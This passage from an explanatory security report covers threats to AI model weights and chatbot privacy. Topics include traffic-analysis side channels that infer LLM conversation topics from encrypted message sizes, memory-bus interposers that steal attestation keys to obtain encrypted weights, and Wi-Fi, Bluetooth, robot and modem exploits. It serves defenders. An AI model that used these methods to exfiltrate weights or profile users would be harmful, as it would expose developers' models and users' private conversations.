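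Keeping possible receivers out of the room is at least as important. At SL4, RAND wants machines that hold weights to be out of sight of windows, away from thin shared walls and in a room without untrusted devices. A ban on phones should also cover watches, which *SmartAttack* (2025) uses as receivers.

The best way to protect a key is to keep it where malware cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to store its keys in a dedicated part of the chip that the rest of the server cannot access. Malware on the server would then have no key to send, whatever channel it used. This would also make the courier system safer, because someone who stole an encrypted drive could not get its key from a compromised server.

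RAND would also eliminate spare keys and recovery procedures at SL5, since attackers could use them, but a laboratory that lost a key would then lose the data for good. Hardware storage also leaves other small secrets exposed, including research techniques and passwords that staff type.

### What an air gap buys

An air gap mainly prevents a thief from carrying out the whole theft remotely. Someone or something has to bring the malware in, and a large model can leave only on a drive or through a connection that should not exist. Guards can search for drives, and frequent tests can find connections. These defenses are probably enough to stop most criminals, since investigators suspect that states are behind every malware family in ESET's study. Against a state's best operation, they delay the theft and give defenders more chances to catch the thief.

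An air gap protects keys and other short secrets much less well than large files such as model weights, so it works best when keys are also stored in hardware. A laboratory with a limited budget should start with frequent exfiltration tests and strict control of drives. Without tests, staff may not notice that a supposedly isolated network has been online for months. Heavy shielding can come later, because the attacks it prevents are slower and have no publicly confirmed victims.

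## What do taps on encrypted links still reveal?

A public AI service cannot operate behind an air gap, so it relies on encryption to keep customers' conversations private and may rely on confidential computing to protect its weights. Neither hides everything from a tap. Someone who records encrypted traffic can measure the size and timing of each message, which is sometimes enough to guess the topic of a conversation. An attacker who can open a server can also tap the connection between its processor and memory and recover keys.

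### Why a chatbot's answers leak

A model writes its answer one token at a time. Most services send each piece as soon as it is ready, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for the whole answer. TLS, the encryption used for secure web pages, hides the content of each piece but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the constant was 102 bytes in DeepSeek's web chatbot. DeepSeek's model writes "severability" as two tokens, "sever" and "ability", so the messages would be 107 and 109 bytes long. An observer who subtracts 102 learns that the tokens have five and seven letters.

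Timing can also help identify what a user asked. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a cheaper method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of an experiment in which researchers used these bursts to tell which of 50 known questions a user had asked. When the model was set to choose its words with little randomness, they were right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the speculative decoding method. With more randomness, the worst result fell to 24%, compared with 2% for chance.

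Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned token lengths back into text. They trained a language model on the target assistant's writing style and had it translate each sequence of lengths into a likely sentence, using the previous sentences as context. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. The method worked on ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot.

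### One topic, 28 models

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, November 2025), a Microsoft study, had the more modest aim of recognising conversations on one chosen topic from the whole sequence of message sizes and timings. The method can work even when a service puts several tokens in each message.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained three kinds of classifier, programs that learn to sort examples, on the encrypted answers. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

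McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by combining its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, with its recall, the share of on-topic conversations it catches. Guessing would score about 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82–84%, and lowest for a small Amazon model, at 71%. For most models, message sizes alone were enough to detect the topic.

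Microsoft (2025) lists who could make such observations: someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router, someone elsewhere on the local network, or a state working through an internet provider. How much a stranger on the same Wi-Fi can see also depends on the network's security. These observers would learn that a connection had probably carried a conversation on a topic they had trained a classifier to find, but they could not read the question or the answer. Microsoft is most concerned about oppressive governments looking for people who discuss protests, banned material, elections or journalism. An internet provider could help such governments because it can usually match a connection to a subscriber.

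### Why most alarms can be false

The scores come from a test in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. A real observer would be looking for a much rarer topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the precision when there is one on-topic conversation among 10,000 others.

Take GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the best classifier scored 90%. Suppose an internet provider watches a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering. If the classifier is set to catch 5% of the latter, it finds five. At that setting, the estimated precision is 1.1%, so those five are among about 455 alarms:

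precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms = 5 ÷ 455 ≈ 1.1%

The classifier wrongly flags only 0.045% of ordinary conversations, but there are a million of them, so it raises about 450 false alarms. It catches only 5 of the 100 conversations it was meant to find, which means false alarms outnumber correct ones by 90 to one.

For 17 other models, McDonald and Bar Or estimated that the classifier would have a precision of 100% while catching 20% of the on-topic conversations. For eight of those models, the estimated precision was still 100% when the classifier caught half. The published percentages fit a test with roughly 2,300 unrelated questions, which is too few to measure an error rate as low as one in 10,000. With the classifier catching 5% of the on-topic conversations, a single false alarm would have reduced the estimated precision from 100% to about 1%. The 100% figures therefore mean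 only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a fairly small test. Microsoft cautions that the amount and variety of its data limit the estimates.

The test was also easy because the on-topic questions were all versions of the same question, while most of the unrelated ones were about distant subjects such as rainbows or coding courses. A classifier in real use would have to distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about tax and banking law.

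On the other hand, an observer could collect more training data, which steadily improved the results for GPT-4o. Watching the same person for longer would help too. At the error rate in the example, someone with 100 ordinary conversations has about a 4% chance of setting off one false alarm but, if the errors are independent, only about a 0.1% chance of setting off two. An observer who ignored single alarms would therefore wrongly accuse far fewer people and could still find those who often return to the topic.

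### Padding, grouping and random filler

A service can disguise its messages in three main ways. McDonald and Bar Or tested each on GPT-4o mini, whose traffic was easy to interpret and unusually hard to protect.

| Fix | What the service does | Classifier's score, before and after | Main cost | Providers that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds random text of varying length to each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly more data | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral |
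| Grouping | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba |
| Random filler | Sends fake messages among the real ones | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | None named |

The drops, though small, matter when the topic is rare. Even before the fix, when the classifier scored 93.4% on GPT-4o mini on Azure, its estimated precision was only 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the on-topic conversations. This helps explain why Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on Azure practical, though McDonald and Bar Or warn that better methods could change that. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models they tested. The companies that already grouped tokens probably did so for technical reasons, and their protection was uneven. The classifier still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent more than four tokens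 per message.

Cloudflare, which runs AI models and relays traffic to those of other companies, added padding in March 2024 in response to the work on token lengths. OpenAI and xAI fixed the Whisper Leak problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI pads streamed answers by default, but developers who trust the network can switch this off to save bandwidth, according to its *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

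Padding and filler can conflict with measures that protect the weights. A service that doubles its traffic with filler needs a higher egress limit, which lets a thief send out more stolen data. Random padding can also hide stolen data, since nobody can predict what it should contain. A company that limits egress should therefore add the padding on a separate machine, after the point where the limit is applied and just before encrypting the answer for the customer.

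Users can avoid most of the problem by choosing a service that sends the whole answer at once, although an observer can still see its total length. Microsoft also suggests a virtual private network (VPN), which carries all of a device's traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. This makes the traffic harder to observe on the local network, but the VPN company can then observe it.

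### What the fixes leave open

A provider's fix protects only the connection where the provider applies it. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways to deliver a model's answers and found full protection only in the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other companies build their own chatbots on these models. Their software receives a padded or grouped answer, unpacks it and often sends it on to the user token by token, which undoes the protection.

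Zhang and colleagues correctly identified the topic of 92% of medical conversations with a chatbot built on GPT, choosing from ten possible topics. The figure was 73% when they observed GPT-4o's answers sent directly from OpenAI. They name only Cloudflare as padding such direct answers, so they probably took this measurement before OpenAI's fix. The weakness in other companies' chatbots does not depend on that timing.

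Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the victim's application as an ordinary customer would and records the traffic each question produces. A language model then writes an answer similar to the closest recorded examples, using only words that fit the victim's message lengths, and a second model guesses the question. They report recovering about 70% of each conversation on average.

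The medical questions followed a fixed questionnaire, so even before the method refined anything, the closest examples scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's question. The legal questions varied more, and their similarity rose from 0.47 to only about 0.57. The method is therefore a serious threat to narrow applications where users ask similar questions, but much less of a threat to open-ended conversation.

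More recent work suggests that the traffic of AI agents also reveals what they are doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Using only the traffic from the answers, they identified which of six kinds of request a user had made 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts, and identified the task about 85% of the time. They were still right 54–59% of the time after removing all information about message sizes, so padding alone would not hide the task.

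Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, without padding or the delays of a real internet connection. Their classifier also only had to choose from a short list of possibilities. The results show how much an unprotected service can leak, but the researchers did not test the fixes that commercial providers have adopted.

Traffic analysis mainly threatens the privacy of conversations, though it can also reveal which model or agent someone uses. It can't reveal the model's weights, because the traffic contains only the model's answers.

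### A tap between processor and memory

A thief who wants the weights could tap the server itself. The processor in a confidential server encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the memory modules plug into slots on the board. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place a small device called an interposer between a module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Protection broken | Cost of the equipment | What the researchers obtained |
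|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel's SGX | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines, signing keys from an AMD one |

TDX and SEV-SNP are the features that create confidential virtual machines, while SGX protects only part of a program.

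WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic encryption of memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted values are identical. An attacker who watches the memory can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the data behind them. When the processor signs something, it looks up values that depend on its secret key. The attacker uses the dictionary to identify those values and work out the key. The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) required watching only one signature.

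Battering RAM is a device that tampers with memory as well as observing it. According to The Hacker News (2025), it can redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old copies. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this gives an attacker full read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

Earlier Intel chips for personal computers resisted such attacks because their encryption varied with every write, but that design could protect only 512 MB of memory. Makers of server chips gave up this stronger encryption to protect up to 1 TB.

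Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker could therefore afford it. Access is harder, because the attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, gives about 15 minutes. A dishonest technician at a data centre might manage the attack in either time, and so could the company that owns the machines.

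### A false machine with a genuine signature

Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one server's memory because the key can be used far from that server. A thief can use it to sign a convincing attestation report for an ordinary, unprotected machine. The model owner's software checks the signature and releases the key the attacker needs to decrypt the weights. The Hacker News quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

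Guards at the owner's data centre do not prevent this, because the attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key at home. The attacker can then use the key to present a false machine as genuine to any owner who accepts reports from that type of processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from an Intel machine whose software was fully up to date, so a check for old software would not have rejected it.

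An accelerator signs its own report with a separate key. Chuang and colleagues did not steal this key, but they presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer, and the software they tested accepted it. They could then run an unprotected AI service that appeared to pass NVIDIA's checks. Such a server could also collect questions from users who chose the service because of its attestation. An egress limit would not help with either theft, because the owner or the user sends the data willingly.

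### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models, the lists of attacks the companies promise to resist. Intel's statement on *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position on the two earlier attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in existing chips through an update. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix.

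The reply is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers in a guarded building, but less satisfactory for a customer who pays for confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator. It also conflicts with NVIDIA's promise to protect against devices on the memory bus. An interposer cannot reach the memory inside an accelerator's package, but NVIDIA's confidential mode also depends on the processor, whose memory is exposed.

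*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, so the attacker does not need physical access to the machine. The attack takes over the chip's security processor through a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, then reads the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The seed is in the chip's fuses, so an update presumably cannot replace it. Milan is only one older generation of processor, but the attack shows that physical security does not protect every attestation key.

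### Tamper protection and lists of trusted machines

Tamper protection would make taps harder to install. Sensors in the server could detect that someone had opened it and erase its secrets, as the SL5 draft suggests for accelerators. The processor would also have to refuse to sign anything until the owner had inspected the machine. Otherwise, an attacker could install a tap while the server was off, then restart the server and make it sign a new report. Such sensors would probably stop a technician with a few unsupervised minutes. They would do less against an attacker who owns the server and can practise on several others, and nothing against a tap installed before the sensors were active.

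Owners can also check which machine they are dealing with. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a data centre's operator sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors. A model's owner would then accept an attestation report only if the processor's number matched a certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. An attestation key stolen from another machine would fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties it to that machine's processor number. Intel offers a similar system for its processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers.

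This would stop an attacker from obtaining the weights with a server at home, but not a technician inside the approved data centre, whom Sakurai's threat model excludes. Owners can adopt it without waiting for new chips, but it identifies only the processor, so they would also need a similar list of accelerators to reject a report taken from another computer.

A lasting repair requires new hardware. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* reports that the Battering RAM researchers recommend stronger memory encryption or memory built into the processor's package. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix soon, partly because the stronger encryption was slower. The SL5 draft's plan to let only the accelerator decrypt an AI model's weights would avoid the problem, because a tap on the processor's memory would record only encrypted weights. The owner would still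 have to verify, without relying on the processor, that the key went to a genuine accelerator.

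## How safe are Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular radios in user devices?

The radios in phones and earbuds have to process signals from strangers' devices, so a flaw in a radio's software can let someone nearby break in. Encryption and attestation can protect a conversation on its way to a server and while the server processes it, but not on a device that an attacker already controls. The attacker is most likely to gain a recording of the user, a work password or initial access to an AI developer's network.

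### How a device joins a Wi-Fi network

A phone and a Wi-Fi router begin with a shared secret called the master key. On a home network, both derive it from the password that everyone in the household uses, an arrangement called Personal. Companies usually use an arrangement called Enterprise, in which each employee logs in separately through an authentication server and gets a different master key.

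Neither side sends the master key over the air. In an exchange of four messages, each side contributes a random number, and both calculate the same session key:

session key = function of (master key, both random numbers, both hardware addresses)

The session key encrypts the traffic between that phone and the router. The router also sends the phone a group key, which every device on the network shares, for messages addressed to all of them.

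Wi-Fi encryption ends at the router. An AI app normally encrypts the conversation separately, so an attacker who breaks only the Wi-Fi encryption learns little more than anyone else who taps the encrypted traffic.

### From WEP to WPA3

The first Wi-Fi encryption, WEP, dates from 1997. It used a 24-bit number to vary the encryption between messages, which allows only about 16.8 million variations. A busy network sending 1,500-byte messages at 11 Mbit/s, a typical speed at the time, would use them all in about five hours and then start repeating them. By 2001 researchers had shown that an eavesdropper could work out a network's key from recorded traffic.

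WPA2 replaced its predecessor in 2004 with much stronger encryption. In 2017, two researchers at KU Leuven disclosed KRACK, a flaw in how devices handled the four-message exchange that sets up encryption keys. An attacker could resend one of the messages and make a device reinstall a session key it was already using. The device then reset its message counter and encrypted new messages in the same way as old ones, which could allow the attacker to recover their contents. FragAttacks, published in 2021, is a group of flaws in the way Wi-Fi splits large messages and combines small ones. Receivers did not check carefully enough which pieces belonged together, so an attacker could sometimes insert data into a protected network or get data out of it. Manufacturers fixed both problems mainly through software updates.

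WPA2 Personal has another weakness that updates do not remove. Someone who records the four messages can test password guesses on their own computer, as with the password hashes from management controllers. WPA3 prevents this with a different exchange, Dragonfly, which requires a new attempt on the network for each guess. Early versions of WPA3 also had flaws, which a later version addressed (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, *AirSnitch*, 2026).

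### Attacks from inside the network

Cafés, universities and conference centres give strangers access to their networks. Many routers therefore offer client isolation, which is meant to stop devices on the same network from reaching each other. No standard defines it, so each manufacturer has its own version. Zhou and colleagues tested seven home routers or router operating systems and four business devices, and found a way to bypass the isolation on all 11.

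One method uses the group key, which every device has. An attacker can label a message as meant for everyone but send it straight to a single victim, bypassing the router so that it can't block the message. Another method exploits routers that block direct messages between devices but still forward the same messages when they arrive by a less direct route.

The most serious method lets an attacker intercept a victim's traffic. Each device on a Wi-Fi network has a hardware address, which its owner can change. An attacker who copied the victim's address and joined through a different network name, such as the guest network, could make the router send them the victim's incoming data. On a Netgear router, Zhou and colleagues took about two seconds to start intercepting traffic in both directions. They then passed the data on, and the victim's YouTube video kept playing without noticeable lag.

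The researchers also tested this on two university networks in different countries, with permission and against their own devices. The victim's device was on the encrypted staff network, and the attacker was on the open guest network. The universities' equipment redirected the victim's incoming traffic to the guest network, which sent it over the air without Wi-Fi encryption. Individual user logins did not prevent this, because they protect the radio connection but do not control where the equipment sends the data afterwards.

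In tests at up to 10 Mbit/s, the victim received 8.6 to 8.9 Mbit/s. At that rate, transferring the 18 GB K2-Horizon model would take about four and a half hours. App encryption would still protect most of what a thief collected. But according to Google figures cited by Zhou and colleagues, 6% of pages loaded on Windows and 20% of those loaded on Linux do not use encrypted connections. Internal company sites are also more likely to be unencrypted, which matters more to an AI developer than to a chatbot user.

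An attacker might also collect passwords. In a test network, Zhou and colleagues intercepted a login request on its way from a Wi-Fi access point to the authentication server. These two machines share a passphrase, and if it is weak, an attacker can work it out from one such request. The attacker could then run a convincing copy of the company's network and intercept the traffic and login details of employees who connect to it.

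Network owners can prevent most of this by putting guests on a separate virtual network, or VLAN, that has no path to the staff network. On one TP-Link access point, this stopped all the techniques. But few tested devices seemed to support VLANs without extra work. Giving each device its own group key stops only the first method, and LANCOM, one of the manufacturers, has added that option.

WPA3 did not prevent the attacks, but it does limit what someone who knows a shared password can do. On a WPA2 Personal network, that person can record the four handshake messages sent when a neighbour's device connects and calculate the session key. WPA3 blocks this, but they can still set up a false network with the same name and password. Enterprise networks resist both of these methods because no two users share a secret.

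### Breaking in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi

An attacker usually has to be nearby to use someone's Wi-Fi. In 2022, Russian spies got around this by taking over computers in neighbouring buildings. The security company Volexity discovered the intrusion at a customer in Washington, D.C., shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, and published its account in November 2024. Volexity concluded that the spies wanted data on projects related to Ukraine (TechTarget, 2024).

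The spies had guessed some employees' passwords but could not use them on the customer's internet services, which also required a second proof of identity. The Wi-Fi network required only a username and password, according to *Russian APT's "Nearest Neighbor Attack" Reveals Critical Security Gap* (2024), a summary by Bastille, which sells wireless monitoring.

According to MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks (*APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*), the spies got within range by breaking into several nearby organisations, one after another, until they found computers with both a wired and a wireless connection. They reached such a computer through its wired connection, turned on its Wi-Fi and used the stolen password to join the target's network. SecurityWeek quotes Volexity as saying the method "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk of arrest.

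Volexity had difficulty identifying the attackers, partly because they mostly used tools already on the computers they entered. A Microsoft report in April 2024 described evidence that overlapped with Volexity's, which led Volexity to attribute the attack to the Russian group best known as APT28 or Fancy Bear.

The target required a second login check on one route into its network but only a password on its Wi-Fi. The published accounts describe no flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, which supports the argument for guarding ordinary routes first. An AI developer would have the same problem if an employee's password were enough to join an office network that leads to source code or research tools. The risk would be lower if the office Wi-Fi gave access only to the internet and staff had to pass a separate check to reach internal systems.

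The standard defence is certificate-based Wi-Fi. The company installs a private key and a signed certificate on each approved device, which the device uses to prove its identity, so an attacker cannot join the network by guessing a password. The device also checks the network's certificate before it logs in, so a false network cannot easily collect anything reusable. Certificates do not stop an attacker who has taken over an approved laptop, since the attacker can use the laptop's connection.

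### How Bluetooth devices pair

Bluetooth devices have to pair before they connect for the first time. They agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as accelerators and virtual machines do, and store the result as a link key. Later, they use this key to identify each other and reconnect without asking the user.

An eavesdropper cannot work out the link key from the exchange, but an attacker positioned between the two devices could pair with each one separately. Two phones can detect this by each showing a six-digit number derived from the exchange for their users to compare. If someone has interfered, the numbers match only about one time in a million. Earbuds have no screen, so they usually pair by a Bluetooth method called Just Works, which skips the comparison and cannot detect an attacker in the middle.

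Researchers have also found weaknesses in how devices agree on keys or later use them. *One Tap to Hijack Them All*, by Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues, lists four such weaknesses in the Bluetooth standard itself.

| Attack | Disclosed | Weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOB | 2019 | Devices could agree on a key with one byte of randomness | An attacker has only 256 keys to try |
| BIAS | 2020 | An attacker could get around the identity check between paired devices | An attacker can impersonate one of them |
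| BLURtooth | 2020 | Pairing over one type of Bluetooth could replace the key for the other | A weak key can overwrite a strong one |
| BLUFFS | 2023 | Keys for separate sessions were not independent enough | Breaking one session can expose others |

The main remedy for KNOB is for devices to reject very short encryption keys. The more recent headphone flaws let unknown devices connect without proper pairing, so an attacker did not need to break the Bluetooth standard itself.

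### Headphones that accepted strangers

Airoha supplies Bluetooth chips and their software to many headphone brands. In June 2025, researchers at the German security company ERNW disclosed three flaws in that software in *Security Advisory* (2025), published on the company's blog, Insinuator. Two let nearby devices connect without pairing, one over Bluetooth Classic and the other over Bluetooth Low Energy. The third was that a factory tool that could read and change the headphones' memory remained accessible in finished products.

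ERNW listed 29 affected products, including models from Sony, Bose, JBL, Marshall and Beyerdynamic. By December, when it published the full details in Insinuator's *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*, it had marked one of them, the Jabra Elite 8 Active, as not vulnerable. The true number of affected products is probably much higher, since the researchers could test only what they bought or borrowed.

An attacker within about ten metres could switch on the headphones' microphone. This usually interrupts whatever the owner is listening to, so it works best on headphones that are on but not in use. It would also tend to cut off a spoken conversation with an AI assistant, so the attacker would be more likely to record a meeting than a full exchange with a chatbot. An hour of telephone-quality speech is only 29 MB, so Bluetooth's low speed does not protect against this.

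The phone is the more valuable target. The factory tool could read the link key that the headphones store and share with the phone. An attacker could then pose as the headphones, connect to the phone and start its voice assistant or place a call. The researchers used such a call to listen through the phone's microphone. They also planned a demonstration at the December 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, in which they would take over the victim's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts. An engineer whose employer sends login codes by telephone could presumably lose a work account in a similar way. The attacker's options depend on the phone's settings, and a locked iPhone allows calls and messages but does not give out notes or location.

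ERNW considers such attacks worthwhile only against people like journalists, diplomats and workers in sensitive industries, because the attacks require skill and physical proximity. Engineers with access to model weights seem to belong in that group.

Fixes were slow to arrive. ERNW reported the flaws in March 2025, and Airoha first replied in late May but sent a fix to its customers within about a week. Each headphone maker then had to build its own update. Some makers did not know they were using Airoha's chips, because another company had designed the Bluetooth part for them. In December, the researchers could name only three brands that had announced updates: Jabra, Marshall and Beyerdynamic.

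### A button nobody had to press

The second headphone flaw involves Google Fast Pair, which lets an Android phone pair with new earbuds in a single tap. Google's rules require earbuds to ignore pairing requests from unknown phones unless the owner has put them in pairing mode, usually by holding down a button. Duttagupta and colleagues tested 25 certified accessories from 16 manufacturers and found that 17 broke this rule. They call the resulting attack WhisperPair.

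The researchers paired with the vulnerable products from 14 metres away in 7 to 39 seconds, with a median of 10 seconds. They could then use the microphone on every hijacked product that had one. ChannelNews' *Security Flaw in Bluetooth Headphones Could Let Hackers Listen In* lists ten affected brands, including Sony, JBL, Xiaomi and Google itself. The Jabra earbuds that were not affected by the Airoha flaws were vulnerable to this flaw.

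Price did not predict security. Sony's flagship WH-1000XM6 headphones failed every part of the test that applied to them, while HP earbuds that cost less than half as much resisted attack. Most of the products that passed used Qualcomm chips, but two products with Qualcomm chips failed.

Four of the products also worked with Find Hub, Google's network for locating lost devices. If the owner had never paired one with an Android phone, an attacker could register it to their own Google account and track the owner. An iPhone user in the test received a warning only after about 48 hours, and it identified the user's own earbuds as the tracker, so many people would probably take it for a mistake. Someone spying on an AI developer could use this to learn where an employee lives or which sites they visit.

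All 17 products had passed Google's certification, which did not test for this error. Google has since updated its tests. The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and manufacturers had 150 days to prepare updates before publication. Updating the accessory is the only remedy, according to WhisperPair, the researchers' website. Resetting the earbuds or turning off Fast Pair on the phone does not help.

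Duttagupta and colleagues also propose changing the way Fast Pair calculates its key:

session key = function of (shared secret, random number created in pairing mode)

The earbuds would create the random number when the owner pressed the button and discard it afterwards. Outside pairing mode, a stranger's request would fail because the earbuds would have no number to use in the calculation. This is safer than relying on each manufacturer to program a rule. Known phones would instead prove that they hold a key from an earlier pairing.

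### Robots that could infect each other

The best-documented case of an AI machine taken over by radio involves robots from the Chinese company Unitree. In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

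Owners use Bluetooth to tell a new Unitree robot which Wi-Fi network to join. Unitree encrypted these messages with the same keys in every robot, so anyone who extracted the keys from one could send messages that all of them would accept. The robots also did not check the network name and password before using them, so an attacker could put a command in the network name and the robot would run it with full control of the system.

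An infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Makris and Finisterre published only a demonstration that restarts a robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could also install software that sends out data and blocks future updates. Neither they nor IEEE Spectrum reported any criminal use of the flaw. *CVE-2025-35027*, the official record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

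The G1 robot holds more private data than a pair of headphones. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes its depth camera, two microphones, laser scanner and satellite positioning. The robot's programs send sound and video to each other unencrypted, and others on the local network can pick them up. The service that handles spoken conversations connects to a remote server without checking that server's certificate, so someone who could redirect the robot's Wi-Fi traffic might pose as the server and collect what people had said to the robot.

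According to the same paper, the G1 sends data to servers in China without telling its owner. The evidence is firm for status reports on the battery, joints, orientation and running services. The robot sent a report of about 4.6 kB every five minutes, which averages about 120 bit/s. The paper also gives a rate of 1.03 Mbit/s for the main connection, more than 8,000 times higher, and does not explain the difference. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their inspection could not confirm whether sound or video left the robot. A 2026 survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, later cited the work as showing that audio was repeatedly captured and sent to distant servers, which goes further than the evidence.

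Attackers can also use a compromised robot to reach other systems. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking agent, developed by the lead author's company, Alias Robotics, on the G1's own processor. The agent mapped the robot's connections and possible ways to attack the manufacturer's cloud, but did not break in. Still, a compromised robot that walks around a laboratory is already past the building's guards and probably connected to its Wi-Fi.

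Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. After the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network until it has the update. An earlier Unitree model, the Go1, also had a serious flaw. The newer flaw does not show that every robot is this exposed, since the survey describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the security benchmark for four-legged robots.

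### The computer inside a phone's modem

A phone's baseband, or cellular modem, runs its own operating system, separate from Android or iOS. It has to handle precisely timed radio signals whatever the rest of the phone is doing. Much of its software is old code in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a message overwrite memory it should not reach, as Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) explains. The phone's security software usually cannot inspect what happens inside the baseband.

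The baseband also has to process messages from base stations before it can verify who runs them. To join a network, a phone must first read announcements from nearby base stations and exchange several messages with one of them. The phone and the network then prove their identities to each other, using a secret that the SIM card shares with the operator. An attacker with a suitable transmitter can set up a false base station and send the phone messages before this check takes place.

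In 2G networks, the phone proves its identity but the mast does not, so a false base station can intercept calls and texts. Later generations require proof from both sides. A false 4G or 5G mast lacks the SIM's secret key, so it cannot complete the connection, but it may be able to force a phone onto 2G or identify who is nearby. 5G can make identification harder by encrypting the subscriber's permanent identifier. Many recent phones let the user turn 2G off, which prevents the easiest kind of interception.

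Stronger authentication does not help if one of the first messages exploits a flaw in the baseband. Most known flaws involve badly formed messages or unsafe use of memory, and researchers have found them in modems from MediaTek and Samsung, among others. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) describes another kind in 5G modems, where a correctly formatted message has contents that put the modem into a state that makes no sense. This often crashes the modem, and the failure is reproducible. A crash disconnects the phone but does not expose any data, so these findings are less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker run code.

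Google's Project Zero team demonstrated the more serious kind by running code on the modems of Pixel phones over the internet, so an attacker would not need to be nearby. In response, Google added protections against memory errors to the Pixel 9. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes how the company then rewrote one risky component for the Pixel 10 in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors. The component reads replies from the domain name system, which modems need for functions such as call forwarding.

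The Hacker News (2026) reports that the Pixel 10 is the first Pixel with any memory-safe language in its modem, but that code is a small part of the modem. The modem's software runs to tens of megabytes, and the Google engineer Jiacheng Lu acknowledged that other critical memory flaws may remain, according to Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware*. Finding such flaws is getting easier. *5uGUE* (2026), a paper from October, uses AI agents to test real 5G devices, starting from published reports of earlier flaws and looking for similar mistakes elsewhere.

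A thief who controls the baseband modem could obtain calls and text messages, including login codes sent by text. Conversations with an AI assistant are harder to get, because the app encrypts them before they reach the modem. The thief would need a second flaw to move from the modem to the main processor, where the conversations are readable. With both flaws, the thief could also use any work accounts open on the phone. The full attack is probably too expensive for most criminals, but states and their spyware suppliers can afford it.

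### Have radio flaws led to stolen weights?

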